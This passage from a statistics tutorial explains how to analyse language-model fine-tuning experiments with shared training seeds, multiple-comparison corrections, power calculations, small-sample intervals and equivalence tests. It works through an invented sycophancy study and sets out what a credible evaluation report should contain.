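With a single shared seed, the team has only one difference and can't estimate how much it would vary with other seeds. Adding prompts would measure the difference between those two trained models more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the dataset or the seed caused it. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, shows how much results can vary by seed. When the model trained on majority-vote answers, it gained 20 of 175 problems and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with the second,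 and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third. The paper reports this spread instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to justify pooling.

### Averaging within each seed

The simplest valid analysis reduces each run to one number. Suppose these are the percentages of sycophantic answers for the baseline and one variant:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
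| Baseline | 23 | 36 | 26 | 33 | 32 | 30.0 |
| Variant | 28 | 44 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 38.4 |
| Difference | +5 | +8 | +14 | +12 | +3 | +8.4 |

The paired t-test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the five differences, which is 4.6 points.
2. Divide it by √5 to get the standard error, 2.06 points. The average difference is 8.4/2.06 = 4.07 standard errors from zero.
3. Compare 4.07 with the t distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. This distribution has wider tails than the normal curve because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

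The p-value is 0.015, and the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from 2.7 to 14.1 points. An unpaired test on the same ten scores gives p = 0.07.

With five seeds per condition, the unpaired test has more degrees of freedom than the paired test, up to eight, so it needs a smaller difference to reach significance, only about 2.3 standard errors. Pairing therefore gives a narrower interval on average only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.3. In larger samples, any positive correlation helps. Sharma equates a paired design with a correlation of 0.5 to one with twice as many independent runs. The team should choose the paired test before seeing the scores, since it remains valid whatever the correlation. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would add another uncounted comparison.

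The paired t-test assumes that the seeds are independent and that the differences between conditions are roughly normally distributed. Unlike the unpaired t-test, it doesn't require the two conditions to be independent. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, call that requirement reasonable in reinforcement learning, where it is met if every run has its own seed. Their example shows that a valid test can still produce a false positive, since two sets of five runs with no true difference between them gave p = 0.031.

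Treating seeds as the unit of replication also limits the claim to the prompts tested. All the runs answered the same 200 prompts, so the spread across seeds can't show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. One method may happen to suit the test set, which Knopov and Shvai call a method-by-sample interaction, and more training runs won't reveal it. If the dataset's true effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of 200 prompts would add a standard error of 30/√200 = 2.1 points. The standard error for prompts in general would then be about 3.0 points instead of 2.06.

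The team likewise trained each variant on only one dataset, so it can make a claim about that dataset but not about flattering book reviews in general. The choice of dataset could matter more than the seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the training data caused more variation than any other source they tested, and generally more than twice as much as random starting weights.

### Flipping signs

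The t-test's normal curve is hard to check with five values. A sign-flip test replaces it with an assumption of symmetry: if the true difference is zero, each seed's difference is as likely to be +5 as −5. The test works like this:

1. Write down every way of assigning plus or minus signs to the five differences. There are 2^5 = 32.
2. Calculate the average difference for each assignment.
3. The p-value is the share of assignments whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

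In the example, all five differences are positive, so only the real assignment and the one with every sign flipped reach 8.4 points in absolute value. The p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. With five seeds, this test cannot give a smaller two-sided p-value, however large the differences. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* gives the same limit for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which flips the signs of ranks.

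| Paired seeds | Smallest possible p-value | Enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | nothing at 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | nothing at 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.031 | one test |
| 9 | 0.0039 | Bonferroni for 8 tests |
| 12 | 0.00049 | Bonferroni for 96 tests |

Even 12 seeds would suffice only if all 12 differences had the same sign.

With many seeds, researchers usually draw sign assignments at random instead of listing them all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) draws 10,000 and calculates

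p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme) / (10,000 + 1)

The added ones keep the p-value above zero, as in Chandrahas's shuffling test.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends claiming an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed values with replacement and records how the average changes. Du applied this rule to small image and text classifiers with three paired seeds. No result met it, and none could have, because the smallest possible p-value with three seeds is 0.25. (Some of Du's p-values are 0.24, presumably because of random draws.) Du expects the rule to have reasonable power from five seeds, but the smallest possible p-value with five is still above 0.05, so the rule needs at least six.

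Du's study also does not show that the rule prevents false positives. Du tested for them by comparing a training method with itself, using the same seed on both sides. Every difference was exactly zero, so no test could have given a false positive.

One of Du's results also shows how much a p-value can depend on assuming normality. On a news classification task, the average improvement was 1.03 points, with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20. With three values, the ends of such an interval are usually the smallest and largest, so the differences were probably 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20. A paired t-test on those would give p = 0.02, while a sign-flip test would give about 0.25. The t-test gives a lower p-value because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, which can't be checked with only three values.

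The bootstrap interval is the weakest of the three here. When all the differences are positive, every resampled average is positive too, so the interval always excludes zero. If there is no true difference, the differences from three seeds will all have the same sign 25% of the time.

The differences between conditions can also be asymmetric. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal averages are therefore not enough to justify flipping signs. Suppose a dataset lowers sycophancy by 1 point in four runs out of five and raises it by 4 points in the fifth, so its average effect is zero. All 12 seeds would still show a decrease about 7% of the time (0.8^12), and each time the result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 96 tests. The test is still valid for testing the stronger claim that the dataset changes nothing, because the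 differences are symmetric if the two conditions have the same distribution of scores.

### Letting both seeds and prompts vary

To make a claim about new seeds and new prompts at once, the team needs to account for both. Seeds and prompts are crossed, meaning that every run answers every prompt. A mixed model for this design adds the prompts to the earlier sum:

answer = condition + seed + prompt + (condition × seed) + (condition × prompt) + noise

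The nine conditions are fixed effects because the team is interested in those particular conditions. The other terms are normally distributed random effects. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) and *DECoVaC* (2019) apply such models to machine-learning experiments. A logistic version is usually more suitable for right-or-wrong answers.

The condition × seed term is essential. A model with only seed and prompt terms accounts for the shared seed effect, which had already cancelled, but still treats the 1,000 differences as independent. Its false positive rate is the same as if the team had never modelled the seeds. The same thing happens if the software estimates the variance of the condition × seed term as exactly zero, which it can do when there are few seeds.

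A mixed model can estimate the interaction's variance from all nine conditions together. For seed averages, this gives (9 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 32 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and reduces the critical value from 2.78 standard errors to 2.04. With a Bonferroni correction for 96 tests, the critical value falls from about 10 to 3.9. This requires assuming that the interaction has the same variance in every condition, which can be badly wrong. In the comparison by Alderete and colleagues, scores varied five times as much across seeds with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

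Resampling avoids the normal curves. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, and developed a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together:

1. Draw 25 seeds with replacement from the original 25.
2. Draw a full-sized set of test examples with replacement.
3. Calculate the difference between the two conditions using only these seeds and examples. If the conditions share seeds, use the same draw of seeds for both.
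4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the differences as the error.

Step 2 must use the same draw of examples for every run. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) reran all its seed-averaged tests this way because all seeds were evaluated on the same test items.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns. One trained BERT on this text from the start, and the other added it at the end. Training from the start appeared to reduce bias by a further 0.064 on a correlation scale, measured across 60 occupations. The one-sided p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The two conditions did not share seeds, so they resampled seeds separately for each. They note that this is conservative unless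 the conditions' errors are negatively correlated, which they consider unlikely.

Resampling both factors may overstate the error slightly. If the resampled differences are normally distributed, the three p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 for seeds, 0.041 for occupations and 0.057 for both. Adding the first two variances gives a standard error of 0.050. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed random effects, and reports that resampling each factor separately is only mildly conservative in most cases.

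Resampling only the examples is a common shortcut, but it can hide variation between seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) trained models on long-term records of individuals and households. When the researchers averaged five seeds and resampled only households, one improvement of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they also resampled seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect.

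However, resampling very few seeds makes the interval too narrow. With five seeds and normally distributed differences, a simple bootstrap gives false positives roughly 15% of the time instead of 5%. To guard against this, *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, which uses three seeds, accepts a claim only if the bootstrap agrees with a t interval with two degrees of freedom.

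### One test for all the comparisons

Each of these analyses gives a p-value for one comparison, and the team can correct its 96 p-values with Holm's method. Sign flipping also offers a way to correct for all 96 comparisons at once while preserving the dependence between them. Statisticians call it the max-statistic method:

1. For each seed, list all 96 differences from the baseline.
2. For each comparison, divide the average difference by its standard error and ignore the sign.
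3. Flip the signs of whole seeds. If a seed flips, all 96 of its differences flip together.
4. Recalculate the 96 statistics and keep only the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every assignment of signs. The corrected p-value of a comparison is the share of assignments in which the largest statistic is at least as big as that comparison's real one.

Because a seed's differences flip together, they keep any correlation that comes from the shared baseline and related traits. If all twelve traits were the same measurement, the correction would be about as mild as a correction for eight tests, whereas Bonferroni would still divide by 96.

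The method also requires fewer seeds. With six seeds, the smallest corrected p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, even for 96 comparisons, whereas Bonferroni needs 12 seeds to get below 0.05. Power will still be poor, because a comparison reaches 0.031 only if its statistic exceeds all 96 statistics under every other assignment except the mirror image. With so few seeds, some comparison will often have a large statistic because its differences happen to be close together.

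The symmetry assumption is stronger here than for a single comparison. If two conditions have the same distribution of scores, the difference between them is symmetric even when the scores are skewed, but eight differences that share a baseline may not be jointly symmetric. Suppose fine-tuning occasionally produces an extremely sycophantic model. When this happens to the baseline, all eight differences fall sharply together. They don't all rise together as often, so flipping their signs creates a pattern that would be rare in real data. The method therefore requires the run-to-run errors themselves to be roughly symmetric.

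The invented team can't use either exact method at the 5% level with its five seeds. It has to train more models or rely on the t-test or the mixed model, both of which assume normality.

### A study with 290 tests

Mao and colleagues' September 2026 study is a good example of how to analyse many comparisons with shared seeds. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards correct answers, but in some conditions a coin flip decided the reward. Some models still became much better at arithmetic.

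One study treats training seeds as the units of replication and pairs runs that share a seed. For example, to compare two stages of a model's training under random rewards, the researchers trained from 25 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from its main training and 12 from a later stage, with eight seeds for each checkpoint. They averaged each seed's scores within a stage, which reduced the 296 runs to eight paired differences. They used exact sign-flip tests for differences in scores.

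Their strongest result comes from comparing two conditions on the same 32 seeds. In the first, the training prompts contained the usual mathematics instructions but random text in place of the question. In the second, the whole prompt was random. The average absolute change in accuracy was 12.6 points in the first condition and 1.1 in the second. The change was larger in the first condition for every seed, so the p-value is the smallest possible for 32 seeds, 2/2^32, or about 5 in 10 billion.

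This result shows that training had a larger effect with the instructions, but not that the effect was beneficial. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the instructions and by 0.1 without them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.33).

Mao and colleagues grouped their exploratory tests into seven families and applied Holm's correction within each, then again over all 290 tests. The main result easily remains significant under both corrections, but the significance of another result depends on the choice of family. Training on real arithmetic questions gave scores 10.3 points lower than training on unrelated questions, with p = 0.0023. The corrected p-value is 0.042 in its family of 18 tests, but would be about 0.66 over all 290.

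Four of the seven families could not have produced a significant result because they had too few seeds for the number of tests. In one family of 12 tests, the later training stage scored higher than the earlier one with all eight seeds, by 17.3 points on average. The p-value was 0.0078, the smallest that eight seeds allow, but the first Holm threshold for 12 tests is 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The other three families had 10, 32 and 53 tests and no more than eight seeds per test, so their p-values could not reach the threshold either. In one of them, correct rewards beat random rewards by 80.5 points on average over four seeds, with p = 0.125. A reader who looked only at the corrected p-values would wrongly conclude that such differences were weak.

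Mao and colleagues chose these 290 tests after seeing their results, and they acknowledge that the correction doesn't cover their other choices, which included an earlier search over 1,224 runs to select the training settings. For one experiment, in which two checkpoints trained on identical answers and rewards, they specified a separate family of six tests before the formal runs.

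## How much data does a corrected comparison need?

Before training anything, a team can estimate how large a difference must be for its study to be likely to detect it. Assuming plausible variation between prompts and training runs, the invented team could reliably detect a change of about 7 points in one planned comparison. With a Bonferroni correction for all 96 comparisons, the change would have to be about 24 points.

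### The smallest difference a study can reliably detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. A difference is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate falls short half the time, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

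minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

Write σ for the standard deviation of the differences on single prompts, so that the standard error is σ/√n. The number of prompts needed to detect a true difference of δ is then

n = (2.80 × σ/δ)²

Suppose the team compares one variant with the baseline on 200 sycophancy prompts, using one training run of each. If the two models get different marks on 25% of the prompts, the difference is +1 or −1 on those and 0 on the rest, so σ is about √0.25 = 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√200, or 3.5 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 9.9 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 785 prompts.

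If the models disagreed on only 5% of prompts, the team could detect a difference of 4.4 points with the same 200 prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this dependence on disagreement to explain why a 3.0-point gain from one technique was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another, on the same number of questions. It describes effects below the minimum detectable difference as "more often missed than found", but that is true only of effects below 1.96 standard errors. In the team's example, the minimum is 9.9 points, but the team would detect a true difference of 8 points more often than not.

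Conversely, a result can be significant even though the study had little power to detect it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions (p = 0.049). If the true gap is 0.46 points, 80% power would require about twice as many questions, and a repeat study of the same size would find a significant gap only about half the time. Of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs that Kotawala examined, 11 had less data than the formula requires for a gap of the observed size.

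Kotawala also warns against taking a sample-size formula that contains only one model's variance and multiplying the result by one minus the correlation, because this gives only about half the required number of questions. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. That example uses a variance of 1/9, but the correct variance is 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. The team should set δ to the smallest difference that would matter to it. A difference observed in a small pilot study is a poor choice for δ, especially if the team pursued it because it looked large.

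### What correction costs

Correcting for multiple comparisons replaces the 1.96 in the formula with a larger critical value. For 96 comparisons, the Bonferroni critical value is 3.47, so the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.47 + 0.84 = 4.31. The same power then requires about 2.4 times as much data, which is (4.31/2.80)².

| Comparisons in the family | Critical value | Detectable with 200 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 5 points |
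|---|---|---|---|
| One, named in advance | 1.96 | 9.9 points | 785 |
| 8 (one trait) | 2.73 | 12.6 points | 1,280 |
| 32 (four traits) | 3.16 | 14.2 points | 1,600 |
| 96 (twelve traits) | 3.47 | 15.2 points | 1,860 |

The first few comparisons cost the most. Going from one to eight requires 63% more data per comparison, while doubling the family from 96 to 192 requires only about 9% more. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 37 models as simulated survey respondents, correcting for all 666 pairs raised the detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Matching the uncorrected figure would have taken nearly three times as much data. (Both figures assume that the difference must pass the first and strictest Holm threshold.)

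Naming one primary comparison in advance removes the need for a correction, and so for the extra data. Cutting the number of traits also helps, but mostly because it frees up prompts. Going from twelve traits to four lowers the detectable difference only from 15.2 to 14.2 points if each trait keeps its 200 prompts. If the team instead uses the freed prompts to give each remaining trait 600, the detectable difference falls to 8.2 points.

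Searching with a loose threshold and then repeating the flagged comparisons also helps when the total budget is fixed. Suppose four of the 96 true differences are 9.9 points and the rest are zero. With 200 prompts per trait and a Bonferroni correction, the team would have only a 25% chance of detecting each real difference. If it instead searched with 100 prompts per trait and flagged every difference with an uncorrected p-value of 0.05 or less, it would flag about seven, and each real difference would have a 51% chance of being among them.

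The other half of the budget would then pay for about 770 new prompts for each flagged comparison, because the team no longer has to test every condition on every trait. With that much data, a real difference would almost always pass a correction for seven tests. The split therefore doubles the overall power, from 25% to about 51%. (These figures ignore variation between training runs.)

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a staged search of this general kind to look for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. It tested 30 to 190 possible biases per model with a Bonferroni correction, and used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage. The biases it detected averaged 3.4 points, which is far too small to detect with 200 prompts at the rates of disagreement assumed above.

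### More seeds, more prompts or more answers?

So far the only source of error has been the prompts and the answers to them. With S training seeds shared by both conditions, n prompts and K answers per prompt from each trained model, the variance of the average difference is approximately

T/S + Q/n + R/(S × n × K)

T is the variance of the true difference between seeds, which is the seed-by-condition interaction. Q is its variance between prompts, and R is the variance from the randomness of single answers. (Prompts can also react differently to different seeds. That adds a term divided by S × n, which more answers can't reduce.)

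Suppose the true difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points between seeds and 20 points between prompts, so T = 8 and Q = 400 in squared points. Setting R to 2,100 keeps the standard deviation of a single difference at about 50 points, as before.

| Seeds × prompts × answers | Seed term | Prompt term | Answer term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 200 × 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 points |
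| 5 × 200 × 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 2.2 points |
| 5 × 400 × 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.9 points |
| 10 × 200 × 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 2.0 points |
| 5 × 2,000 × 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 × unlimited × 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 points |

Adding prompts reduces two of the three variance terms but not the seed term. With five seeds, the seed term makes up half of the variance once the team has (5 × 400 + 2,100)/8, or about 510 prompts. From there, adding more prompts can reduce the standard error by at most 29%. At 2,000 prompts, the seed term makes up about 80% of the variance, so the team should train more models instead of adding prompts.

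The same thing happens when questions come from a few shared sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many problems generated from each template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

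Extra answers to the same prompt are usually the least useful data to buy. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one answer per prompt gives the smallest variance if new prompts cost nothing and the total number of answers is fixed. Even if each new prompt cost the invented team as much as 100 answers, two answers per prompt would be only about 3% more efficient than one.

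A power calculation can overstate how much data a study has if it counts repeated attempts at a task as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* used 36 programming tasks, and its power calculation treated repeated attempts at a task as additional pairs. The study ended up with 13 attempts per task, or 468 pairs for each model. Because attempts at the same task were correlated, those pairs carried only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome.

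When a claim concerns only a fixed benchmark, an evaluator who has already used every question can improve the estimate only by collecting more answers to the same questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula in which the variance from choosing M of a benchmark's N questions is multiplied by 1 − M/N, so this variance is zero when M = N.

### How few seeds raise the cost further

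The multiplier of 2.80 assumes that the team knows its standard error precisely. A paired t-test on five seeds estimates the standard error from only five differences, which raises the multiplier to about 3.8. For the 200 prompts tested, the standard error is √(1.6 + 2.1) = 1.9 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 7 points. A Bonferroni correction for 96 tests raises the critical value to about 10 and the multiplier to more than 12, so the minimum detectable effect rises to about 24 points.

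Ten seeds would reduce these figures to about 4 and 9 points. The gain is so large for the corrected test because the t distribution's tails shrink quickly as seeds are added. A mixed model that pools the interaction's variance over all nine conditions would also bring the corrected figure down to about 9 points with the original five seeds, if the variance really is the same in every condition. (An exact sign-flip test is no alternative, since five seeds can't give a p-value below 0.0625.)

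Planning requires estimates of the variances, and small pilots tend to underestimate them. Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning methods with five seeds each and calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed. They needed ten seeds for 80% power. They also showed that a five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, in which case a team might plan for seven runs when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot.

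Existing results can sometimes serve as a pilot study. Qiu used ten published submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much precision a new evaluation would lose by drawing its 40 tasks from only a few code repositories. For the typical submission, the predictions were within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories, though they varied more for individual submissions. A team is unlikely to have a similar archive of results showing how its own fine-tuned models vary across training seeds.

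### Scores from a few dozen questions

Suppose a model answers all 30 questions in a test correctly. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/30) = 0, so the 95% confidence interval contains only 100%. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score 21% of the time.

The problem is that the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true score, calculates the standard error that it would imply, and keeps the true score if the observed one is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With s for the observed score and z = 1.96, this gives

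[s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 30 out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30/(30 + 1.96²) = 88.6% to 100%. A true score of 88.6% would give a standard error of 5.8 points, and 1.96 × 5.8 = 11.4 points, which is the distance from 88.6% to 100%. For 0 out of 30, the interval is 0% to 11.4%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero.

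Besides the Wilson interval, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the central 95% interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. In their simulations, the normal formulas also gave intervals that were too narrow for clustered questions and paired comparisons, and bootstrap intervals did no better.

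Their case is convincing for single scores, but their simulations have limits. They tested samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, so their warning against using the normal formulas below a few hundred questions extends beyond the sizes they tested. They say they deliberately avoided naming an exact cutoff. Their figure of 92.5% coverage at 100 questions is also an average over all true accuracies. By my calculation, the usual interval at that size contains the true accuracy 94% of the time when that accuracy is 50%, but only 63% of the time when it is 99%. The formula is therefore far less reliable for a rare behaviour than for one that appears in a third of answers.

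The simulations also favoured the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, though, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal formulas.

Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cast doubt on the earlier advice about paired comparisons. The earlier Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong scores performed worse with more than about 125 questions. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and was much faster to compute. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the normal formula, so its width stays above zero even when the two models agree on every question.

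Wilson intervals have limitations too. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, their coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95%, but fell to 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. They also assume independent observations. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports an interval of 88.6% to 100% for several results based on 30 answers, and warns that this interval can't support claims about other scenarios because the study used only one. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt, and intervals that accounted for this were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

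### When a difference is not significant

Small samples and strict corrections both produce many non-significant results, which reports often describe as "no change". Suppose a variant scores 1 point above the baseline on the 200 prompts in the first example, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The difference is far from significant, but its 95% interval runs from −5.9 to +7.9 points, so the dataset could have raised sycophancy by 7 points.

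*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a result. In a pilot study of how different models interpret stored memories, one change to the method made a difference of 0.009 on the main measure, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The smallest effect the pilot could reliably detect was about 0.033, and detecting one of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data. The paper concludes that the pilot can't distinguish a small effect from none.

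The same caution applies to quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Developers usually hope to show that it does little harm, and an underpowered test can easily miss real harm. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of quantized models with the originals are routinely underpowered, and that researchers should state the minimum detectable effect in advance.

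To support a claim of no important change, the team needs an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the data, choose the largest change that would be too small to matter, say 5 points.
2. Test whether the data rule out an increase of 5 points or more, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
3. Test in the same way whether they rule out a decrease of 5 points or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

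This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. In the example, the interval runs from −4.8 to +6.8, so the team can't claim equivalence. The team can report that an increase of up to 6.8 points is compatible with the data.

Showing equivalence often takes more data than finding a difference. If the variant truly equals the baseline, the team needs about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of passing both tests. If the true difference is 2 points, still well within the limit, the team needs about 1,720.

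A claim that a variant is unchanged on all twelve traits needs no correction, just like the claim that it is safe on all of them, but requiring every trait to pass reduces power. If each trait has an 80% chance of passing and the traits' errors are independent, all twelve pass only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,600 prompts per trait. If the team instead searches the 96 comparisons for ones it can call unchanged, it is selecting results again and needs to correct the equivalence tests as it would any others.

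## What should a credible evaluation report contain?

Suppose a team claims that training on flattering book reviews makes a model more sycophantic. To check the claim, a reader needs to know how many comparisons the team made and which observations it treated as independent. The team can report most of this in three tables, one each for the design, the scores and the differences between conditions.

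### The design table

| Item | The invented study | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Eight fine-tuned variants and a baseline fine-tuned on neutral data | With twelve traits, there are 96 comparisons with the baseline, or 432 among all pairs |
| Traits | Twelve, with one main comparison on sycophancy | Whether the headline matches the main comparison |
| Prompts | 200 per trait, the same for every condition | Whether the team could pair scores by prompt |
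| Clusters | 200 per trait, because no two prompts share a template or passage | Whether the prompts count as independent |
| Training seeds | Five, reused by every condition. Each fixes the starting weights, dropout and data order | Whether a test paired by seed is appropriate, and how many pairs it has |
| Answers | One per prompt from each trained model, none missing | Whether the data file is complete |
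| Sampling seeds | Different for each training run, trait and prompt, but the same for every condition | Whether conditions share noise, and whether prompts share it by accident |
| Judge | One model with one set of instructions. People labelled 100 sycophancy answers per condition | Whether the judge's errors differ between conditions |
| Hardware | All runs with a given seed used the same machine | Whether a change of machine could explain a difference |

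The entry for training seeds must state that the conditions share them, because "five seeds per condition" could also describe a study with 45 different seeds. For the sycophancy scores in the worked example with five seeds, the correct p-value would be 0.015 if the conditions shared seeds and 0.07 if all 45 seeds were different.

The numbers in the table should also multiply to the number of marked answers, which here is 9 × 5 × 12 × 200 = 108,000. If the data file has fewer rows, the team should report how many answers are missing from each condition. Suppose the software discarded 50 of a variant's 1,000 sycophancy answers because they ran too long. If all 50 were sycophantic and the rate across all 1,000 was 38.4%, the reported rate would be 334/950, or 35.2%.

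### Scores and differences

The table below shows results for five of the study's 108 combinations of condition and trait. The book review scores for sycophancy come from the earlier example. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Condition and trait | Score | Error across runs | Error across prompts | Runs | Prompts | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, sycophancy | 30.0% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
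| Book reviews, sycophancy | 38.4% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer-service chats, sycophancy | 31.0% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Baseline, refusal | 83.0% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Book reviews, refusal | 75.6% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5 | 200 | 200 |

The standard error across runs comes from the spread of the five run averages, and the standard error across prompts comes from the spread of the 200 prompt averages. A reader can check the second against the formula for 1,000 independent answers, which gives 1.4 points for the baseline's sycophancy. If the table had shown 1.4 instead of 2.3, the team would have ignored that five answers share each prompt. The clusters column also lets a reader check for shared templates. If the team had written its 200 prompts from 20 templates, that column would contain 20, and a standard error of 2.3 points would be suspiciously small.

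The p-values in the comparison table come from t-tests on the five differences between variant and baseline runs with the same seed. The adjusted p-values use Holm's method.

| Comparison with the baseline | Difference | Unadjusted 95% interval | Raw p | Adjusted p | Family size | Unit of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, sycophancy | +8.4 | +2.7 to +14.1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1, named in advance | Training seed |
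| Book reviews, refusal | −7.4 | −10.8 to −4.0 | 0.0036 | 0.34 | 95, exploratory | Training seed |
| Customer-service chats, sycophancy | +1.0 | −2.6 to +4.6 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 95, exploratory | Training seed |

With five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the difference. The first interval extends 5.7 points, so the standard error is about 2.05 points and the difference is 4.1 standard errors from zero, which agrees with the p-value. An interval of 5.0 to 11.8 would be a warning sign, because the team would get roughly that by treating all 1,000 differences between single answers as independent, if those differences had a variance of 0.3.

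Readers can also check the two tables against each other. The standard errors are 2.4 and 3.1 points for the two conditions and about 2.06 for their difference, which, by the formula for paired standard errors, implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the paired scores. That is plausible, though five pairs are too few to measure it well. A paired standard error below 0.7 points (3.1 − 2.4) would be impossible, because it would require a correlation above 1.

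The refusal result has the smaller raw p-value, so a team that reported only raw values might well have put it in the headline. Its adjusted value is 0.34 because it had the smallest p-value of 95 exploratory comparisons. The sycophancy result needs no correction only because the team named that comparison in advance. A reader who doubts this can correct for all eight comparisons on sycophancy. If 0.015 were the smallest of those eight p-values, Holm's method would raise it to 0.12.

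Readers can recalculate Holm's adjustment only if they have every raw p-value in the family, so the full table needs 96 rows. That would take about two pages of an appendix.

The last column gives the scope of each claim. These intervals treat training seeds as the unit of replication, so they apply only to the 200 prompts tested.

### What the tables leave out

The design table lists the comparisons in the final study, but the team may have made others earlier. It could have scored a thirteenth trait and dropped it, or rewritten the judge's instructions after seeing the first results. A short paragraph listing these attempts lets readers add them to the family of comparisons if they think they belong there.

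The team also needs evidence that it named the main comparison in advance. A dated public file, posted before the first training run, should state the main comparison, the test, the family of comparisons and the rule for excluding answers. Without that file, a reader has to take the team's word that the appropriate p-value is 0.015 rather than 0.12.

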